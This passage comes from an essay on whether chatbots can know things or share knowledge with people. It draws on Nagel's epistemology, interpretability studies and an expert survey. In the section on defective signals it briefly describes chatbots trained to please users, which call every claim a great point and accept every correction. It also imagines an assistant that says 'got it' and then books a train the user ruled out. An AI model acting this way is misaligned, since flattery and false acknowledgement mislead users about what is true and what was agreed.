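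Nagel recalls Augustine's example of an eavesdropper who overhears an atheist recite a proof that the soul is immortal. The atheist doesn't realize that what he recites is true, but the eavesdropper sees that the proof is sound and so learns its conclusion. A model could be in the atheist's position and its readers in the eavesdropper's, so we can gain knowledge from its proof whether or not the model has any. To test whether the model is more like the eavesdropper, we could put an error in one step and see if it detects it, or ask it to adapt the proof to a slightly different theorem.

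### Looking inside the models

The birthday case depends on telling recall from guessing. Both may produce the same words, so researchers have looked at what happens inside the network.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of internal features that lead the model to decline questions by default, and others that switch this off when a question concerns a familiar name. The model answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

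This mostly tracks whether a name is familiar, though it looks a little like a sense of what one knows. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to stop the model from declining, although it didn't have the answer.

Other researchers have looked for a representation of truth itself. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a direction in the internal states of several models that separates simple true statements from false ones. By shifting the states along this direction, they could make a model treat a false statement as true, so the model itself uses the information that observers can read from its states. But models may not represent truth in the same way across tasks. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that error detectors trained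 on one kind of task often failed on another. They also found cases where a model's internal states indicated the right answer even though it kept giving a wrong one.

Marks and Tegmark's finding is better evidence of something like belief than of knowledge, though. A model can represent a false sentence as true, just as a person can believe something false, and they could make it do so at will. To find knowledge on Nagel's account, researchers would have to identify a narrower type of state, one the model is in only when it is right. A stable memory from a reliable source might be an example. But the doubt about AlphaZero's estimates applies here too, since such states may not form a real type inside the network.

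### Other answers

The philosopher L. A. Paul is more willing to credit language models with knowledge. In *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, a lecture to neuroscientists in Chicago, Paul (2024) suggested that we can think of a language model as realizing a certain type of mind, with a certain type of knowledge. She also asked how that knowledge relates to the more ordinary kind that people have.

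Nagel's account leaves less room for a special kind of machine knowledge, because it holds that anything in a factive mental state, meaning one that is possible only towards truths, knows something. A model's state might arise very differently from ours, as seeing does from remembering, but if it is mental and factive, it is ordinary knowledge. A state that the model could also have towards falsehoods isn't knowledge of any kind.

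Others deny that chatbots have beliefs or knowledge. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, starts from the premise that how these systems are designed and built gives us "no good reason" to suppose that they have intentions, beliefs or knowledge. He is right that nobody designed them to have beliefs. But the design mostly determines how a network learns, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out what it has learned.

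Bogardus (2026), in *Can a Machine Understand?*, sets a standard for knowledge that none of this research could show a model meets. He argues that genuine knowledge requires rational insight and responsibility to truth, which go beyond statistical prediction of text. This is a deeper disagreement with Nagel, who credits AlphaZero with knowledge. Requiring rational insight may also mean that infants don't know anything. Bogardus could accept that result, or he could say that infants know things in a lesser sense, but then a language model might too.

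Fierro and colleagues asked the professionals. Of their 105 respondents, about half were philosophers and 36% were computer scientists.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided or found the question unclear. The respondents' doubts were mostly about language models in particular, since only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. The sample was small (11% of the philosophers is about six people), and the answers date from 2024, when models were much weaker.

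Fierro and colleagues didn't ask about factive mental states in their survey, so the results don't clearly count against Nagel. 84% of the philosophers rejected the statement that stood for Williamson's view of knowledge, but Fierro and colleagues took that view to mean that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", which on one reading covers anything it outputs. Williamson and Nagel would reject that too, since a model can output falsehoods.

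### Is the feeling that a chatbot knows any evidence?

When you talk to a chatbot about a subject you understand well, it is hard to avoid the impression that the chatbot knows a lot about it. Epistemologists normally give some weight to such impressions. Whether they should here depends on how different this case is from those in which we learned to recognize knowledge.

At the end of her Sosa Prize lecture, Nagel says she thinks the most helpful examples are realistic ones, such as Plato's case of mistaking one man for another at a distance. She is "far from certain" that cases well outside our natural understanding have the same value. She had philosophers' more exotic thought experiments in mind and doesn't mention chatbots, but her doubt seems to apply to them too. We learned to recognize knowledge from people, who usually can't talk fluently and in detail about a subject unless they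 know something about it, whereas a chatbot can be just as fluent when it is guessing.

The impression may also feel just as strong in cases where it is unreliable. In the Locke Lecture handout, Nagel proposes that we see someone as knowing when the case is closer to a prototype of knowledge than to any prototype of ignorance. A rule like this gives an answer even when all the prototypes are far away. If FaceNet had to match a photo of a teapot to the nearest known face, it would still pick a face. Williamson has a similar worry about philosophical examples in general. According to the PhilPeople abstract of Nagel's forthcoming *Fitting Data in Philosophy*, he thinks some of our natural judgments about them are bad data, because they come from rules of thumb operating outside their "safe zones".

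Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that the better these systems imitate human language, the more prone we become to see them as human-like, and that words such as "knows" and "believes" make this worse. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot knows something. But the feeling that a machine *obviously* can't know anything deserves no more trust, because it is also a judgment about an unfamiliar kind of case.

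Nagel adds that we may be able to find the boundary of the zone only by trial and error. As chatbots become more familiar, people who use them daily find out which answers are right. They may learn to rely on a model for capital cities but not for obscure birthdays, just as they learn which colleague to ask about which subject. Impressions corrected in this way would be decent evidence of where a model's answers are reliable, but much poorer evidence that its states are mental, because a correct answer looks the same to the user whether or not a mind produced it.

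## Whether people and chatbots can share knowledge

Suppose you and a colleague each learn that your office is about to close. If neither of you realizes that the other has heard, you both know it but can't plan around it together. Once one of you mentions it and the other says "yeah, I heard", you have common knowledge, which is knowledge that a group openly shares.

In her Chicago lecture, "Natural and mechanical conversations", Nagel argues that conversations with chatbots "do not work to produce states of shared knowledge", according to the abstract on PhilPeople. Whether a chatbot knows anything is a separate question, since you and your colleague both knew about the office before you shared that knowledge. Nagel's answer depends on a theory of what human conversation does and how it works.

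### Why people talk

People spend only about a tenth of their conversations planning what to do. The rest has no obvious practical use, and Nagel thinks curiosity drives most of it. Philosophers have traditionally defined curiosity as a desire for knowledge for its own sake. In "Natural Curiosity", Nagel asks how this definition could apply to animals such as rats and octopuses, which also seem curious but may be incapable of "such a fancy desire".

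Nagel's solution, summarized in *Common knowledge and its limits* (2024), is that curiosity can also be described as an appetite for surprise. Animals learn when their predictions fail, so an animal that finds surprise rewarding will seek out situations it can learn from, even without a concept of knowledge. Nagel considers the two descriptions equivalent.

But a program rewarded for any surprise might watch television static forever without learning anything, because static is always unpredictable. An appetite for surprise leads to learning only when it is for surprises that improve one's picture of the world. Nagel seems to mean surprises of this kind, since she connects surprise with significant updates to a model of reality.

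Other people are usually the most complex things around us, so talking to them is a good way to be surprised. This also explains why a listener will put up with hearing that the bus was crowded this morning if the story is leading to something unexpected, such as a mild-mannered colleague on that bus plotting something nefarious. The speaker benefits too, because the listener may know more about the colleague.

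### What "mhm", "huh?" and "oh" do

Listeners constantly make short responses that show how a conversation is going. Linguists call these backchannel signals. Suppose Maya is telling her neighbour Tom about a man who came to look at their roof. Tom says "mhm", and she goes on. She then says that the man is buying the building, but a lorry drowns her out. Tom says "huh?", so she repeats it, and this time he says "oh".

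Tom showed with "mhm" that he was following, without agreeing to anything. His "huh?" showed that Maya's news hadn't reached him, so they didn't yet share even the knowledge that she had told him. He accepted the news with "oh", which also showed that it surprised him. If he had already known, he would probably have said "yeah". If he had answered with a doubtful "mm", he would have acknowledged that Maya had said it, but they would not have shared the knowledge that the man was buying the building.

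On some theories, whatever a speaker says becomes common ground unless somebody objects. Nagel replies that these theories make it hard to explain why listeners send so many positive signals. In one large collection of video calls, listeners produced about a thousand backchannel words an hour and nodded or shook their heads about every three seconds. In her model, the speaker proposes something and the listener has to accept it before the pair has judged it to be true.

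Speakers depend on this feedback. In an experiment by Janet Bavelas and colleagues, people told a story about a narrow escape to listeners who pressed a hidden button whenever they heard a word beginning with "t". The distracted listeners gave fewer signals and almost never responded to anything specific in the story. The speakers told their stories badly, rambling and repeatedly explaining why the escape had been narrow. In another experiment, researchers swapped listeners' responses and found that speakers tend to elaborate after an "oh" and move on after an "mhm".

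These experiments show that backchannel signals help people talk, but not that the signals lead to knowledge. A storyteller who only wanted to entertain would also do worse with a distracted listener. Nagel brings in knowledge because mistakes have consequences. If we agree to meet at a restaurant and find it closed, we become more careful about accepting claims that a place is open. Over many conversations, people should learn from rewards and disappointments to agree on things mainly when they are true. This is plausible for restaurants, but less so for gossip that nobody checks.

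### Knowing something together

On the usual, iterative definition, you and I have common knowledge of something if we each know it, each know that the other knows it, each know that the other knows *that*, and so on without end.

A prison example shows why someone might want all these levels. The locks will open if Alice and Bob press two buttons in separate yards at noon on Sunday, but anyone who presses alone faces disaster. Each has found the plans in the library, unaware that the other has too. If Alice sees a video of Bob reading them, she knows that he knows, but he may not know that she does, so she can't count on him to press. If Bob then sees a video of Alice reading them, he has the same worry about her. Further videos add levels of knowledge but always leave another doubt of the same kind, whereas a phone call would solve the problem immediately.

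But nobody on a phone call seems to work through an endless series of thoughts. *Mindreading in conversation*, which Nagel wrote with Evan Westra in 2021, deals with a related puzzle. Chatting with a friend usually feels easy. But according to the abstract on PhilPeople, standard models of conversation require constant, rapid inferences about what others have in mind, while much evidence suggests that working out people's beliefs is slow and taxing.

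Williamson's deeper objection is based on safety. Suppose you can judge a tree's height by eye to within a metre. For you to know that it is over 10 metres tall, it must be at least 11, or you could easily have been wrong. For you to know that you know this, it must be at least 12, because at 11.5 metres it would be too close to a height at which you wouldn't know. Each further level adds a metre, so no tree is tall enough for infinitely many levels of knowledge. Williamson argues that knowledge about what other people know has the same problem. The philosopher Harvey Lederman concludes that if common knowledge has to be iterative, people have no substantial common knowledge. Nagel concludes instead that the iterative definition is wrong.

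On her integrative model, a group has common knowledge when its members share a single state of mind of a kind that is possible only towards truths. She compares this to using sight and touch together to judge the width of a metal bar. Suppose your typical error, *σ*, is 2 millimetres by sight and 4 by touch. If the errors are independent, the best way of combining the two senses gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{4^2} = \frac{5}{16}$$

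so your typical error falls to about 1.8 millimetres. Touch is worse than sight here, but using both is better than using sight alone.

Two people can improve on each other's judgment in a similar way. If I tentatively suggest something and you say "yes, exactly", we may come to know it together even though I didn't know it before. Nagel thinks this can sometimes happen even when neither of us knew it beforehand. The iterative model rules this out because it requires each person to know the fact for the group to know it.

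Nagel calls the comparison rough because your eyes and hands aren't independent agents. But she still says that the group "has a mind of its own", and conversational habits are weak evidence for such a strong claim. A more modest view would be that two people can act together because they have learned to respond to each other's signals, with no mind involved except theirs. This would also explain why a phone call would get Alice and Bob out of prison. It would also make it easier to share knowledge with a machine, which would only need the right habits.

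### Her argument about chatbots

Together with the theory above, the abstracts of Nagel's 2026 talks suggest this argument:

1. Human conversations tend towards shared knowledge because the participants are curious and the listener's signals show what the pair has accepted.
2. Chatbots aren't curious in the relevant way, and their backchannel signals are defective.
3. So conversations with chatbots do not work to produce shared knowledge.

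The account of human conversation and the conclusion come from the Chicago lecture. The claim about defective signals comes from the abstract of a talk Nagel gave in Nebraska that April, which appears in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *2026 Chambers Conference Schedule* (2026). She attributes the defect to "both training and cognitive architecture". The claim that chatbots lack curiosity is an inference, though Nagel's newer CV lists a talk four days later called "Curiosity in Natural and Mechanical Conversations".

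Nagel's conclusion is about what these conversations *work* to produce, so it allows for exceptions. A broken thermostat doesn't work to keep a room at 20 degrees, even if the room happens to be at that temperature.

A chatbot's signals might be poor for several reasons. Transcripts often leave out nods and "mm", so a network that learns from text gets few examples of them. Later training may reward replies that please users, which encourages a chatbot to call everything a great point. If it says this equally often about true and false claims, the response doesn't help users tell them apart. A typical text chatbot also replies only after you have sent your whole message, so it can't say "huh?" halfway through.

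But people who text each other also communicate without nods. *Backchannels in the lab and in the wild* (2024) reports that the signals people use depend on whether they communicate by video, audio or text, and on what they are trying to do. Nagel suggests that texting adapts habits from face-to-face conversation. If friends can share knowledge by text, the medium alone can't prevent a person and a chatbot from doing so.

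In the Nebraska abstract, Nagel adds that defective signals make conversations less valuable as a source of knowledge. She finds the effect subtle when one participant is human and much more striking when both are machines. Her model suggests that the difference depends on whether the listener rejects false claims. Suppose a speaker makes 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the listener accepts all the true ones but rejects 8 of the false ones. Only about 2% of the 92 claims they both accept are false, compared with 10% if the listener accepts everything. A person talking to a chatbot can still reject its mistakes, but two chatbots that readily agree with each other lose this protection. They may also have learned the same errors from the same texts.

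A language model does have something like surprise, so the claim about curiosity needs care. The error formula from its training, −log *p*, also measures how unexpected each word of a user's message is. But a misspelling can be as unexpected as important news, and training a model to predict text teaches it to reduce this kind of surprise, not to seek it. Curiosity in Nagel's sense requires the model to choose what to say or ask because it might learn something from the answer.

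Connolly doubts that chatbots have intentions, beliefs or knowledge, yet notes that they converse well and that theories of conversation rely heavily on such states. Nagel's model removes part of this tension, because if Maya and Tom don't need endless thoughts about each other's thoughts, we can't exclude a chatbot from conversation for lacking them. But the model still requires a sincere speaker and a listener who really accepts what the speaker says, and it isn't clear that a chatbot can be either.

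### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

Williamson holds that you should assert something only if you know it. This explains why "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any plain statement, and why it sounds odd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is". A lucky guess stated as fact breaks this rule even though it is true.

Nagel comes close to this view in a note, where she writes that her approach is in line with the idea that people signal knowledge when they state something without hedging, and something less when they hedge. She doesn't discuss machines there, and she doesn't seem to have said publicly whether a chatbot's output counts as assertion.

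Williamson's rule is that one should assert only what one knows. If chatbots make assertions, they break this rule whenever they guess someone's birthday and state the date as a fact. But the rule may not apply to them. In a keynote lecture, the computational linguist Schlangen (2025) argued that only persons can make assertions and that language models aren't persons, so chatbots produce only "loose talk". His claim about personhood is the controversial part. If assertion requires someone who can take responsibility for a statement, a company could perhaps do that for its chatbot, as it does for a printed timetable. The company would then be informing passengers through the timetable, but they wouldn't think they were having a conversation with the timetable.

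Mallory goes further in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, saying that on widely accepted theories of meaning, a chatbot's outputs should be meaningless because it has no intention to communicate and doesn't follow the conventions of a language. Yet he also says it may sometimes be more rational to trust a chatbot than a person. He tries to reconcile these points by treating our dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

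You can learn real facts through make-believe. If a guide uses a toy boat to show how a ship sank, you may learn which side hit the rocks. In the same way, you could pretend that a chatbot is telling you something and learn something true. But the shared knowledge would only be part of the pretence, so Mallory's view would lead to Nagel's conclusion for a different reason. Mallory's view is less convincing for users who think they are having a real conversation, because they aren't obviously pretending, even if they are mistaken.

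Nagel's model doesn't require the speaker to know something before the pair can know it. A speaker's tentative suggestion may become knowledge when the listener confirms it. So even if a chatbot never knows what it tells you, that doesn't rule out coming to share knowledge with it. Sincerity is a harder requirement for a chatbot to meet, because a system that will defend either side of a question on request may not have a view to express sincerely.

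### Learning without sharing

Nagel's conclusion is compatible with people learning from chatbots all the time, because people can also learn from each other without sharing what they learn. Suppose Tom believes Maya's news that the man is buying the building, but gives a doubtful "mm" because he doesn't want to admit it. Both now know this, and Maya may even see from Tom's face that he believes her. On Nagel's view, they still don't know it *together*, because he hasn't openly accepted it.

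A chatbot's answer can teach you something, as a book or a thermometer can, if you have good reason to rely on it. Even a wrong answer can help. In *When wrong LLM answers get you to the right information*, Caulfield recommends treating each answer as a "submission into the common ground", pressing for evidence, and looking for smaller claims that may be true even if the main one is false. This is good advice, but the user does all the evaluating and, if the chatbot agrees with every correction, is the only one deciding what to accept.

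Two people can also share knowledge that they get from a machine. Nagel discusses a loudspeaker announcement in a waiting room, which seems to become common knowledge among the passengers even if they don't look at each other or speak. She counts this among the most challenging cases for her theory, because the passengers don't obviously exchange signals. She replies that people know from experience what kinds of thing others will notice. Similarly, if you and a friend read a chatbot's answer on the same screen, you may share that knowledge with each other. If Nagel is right, you don't share it with the chatbot, just as the passengers don't share theirs with the loudspeaker.

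Whether the chatbot shares any of this knowledge matters most when you and it need to act together. If you tell an assistant that you can't travel before ten and it replies "got it", you will stop checking train times yourself. If it then books the nine o'clock train, you only seemed to have an agreement.

### Voice, memory and agents that ask questions

A voice chatbot that listens while it speaks could say "mhm" or "huh?" at the right moment. This would remove one limitation of text, but good timing alone wouldn't show that the signals mean anything. We could test that by garbling part of a sentence and seeing whether the chatbot asks about it. We could also give it expected and unexpected news and see whether it says "oh" mainly to the unexpected news, and check whether it later relies on what it appeared to accept.

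Memory would help with this last test. Nagel's complaint that language models don't learn during a conversation is only partly right, since a model can use what you said earlier without changing its parameters, and a chatbot with stored notes can do so weeks later. It could then keep track of what is new to the two of you. Even babies can do this. In one experiment, an adult and a baby played with all but one of a set of toys. The adult then pointed vaguely and said "Oh wow! Look at that!", and babies of 12 and 18 months took this to mean the toy they hadn't played with together, although the baby already knew all of them. A chatbot that could do something similar would have a record of what you had both encountered, but that alone wouldn't make it a shared experience.

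Agents that ask questions pose a stronger challenge to Nagel's argument. An agent that asks "Which Friday?" before booking a table may only be filling in a form, so its question isn't evidence of curiosity, but Nagel's theory doesn't always require curiosity. She says that in conversations about plans, the rewards of acting together successfully can also teach people to accept what is true. She uses the same idea to explain why listeners often ask "It starts when?" and not just "huh?", which is easier to say but makes the speaker repeat everything. Developers can reward an agent for completing tasks, and it could learn to ask precise questions for the same reason.

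It would be awkward for Nagel to reply that such an agent has no mental states to share, because she credits AlphaZero with knowledge despite its lack of curiosity. Her better reply is that people have "parallel cognitive equipment". Maya can rely on Tom's "oh" partly because they have similar senses and instincts, and learned to converse in much the same way. A chatbot's "oh" may come from a very different process, so its user would have to learn separately what it indicates. Users could learn this with practice, as people do with unfamiliar colleagues, but the chatbot would also have to learn when a user's acceptance of a claim is a sign that it is true.
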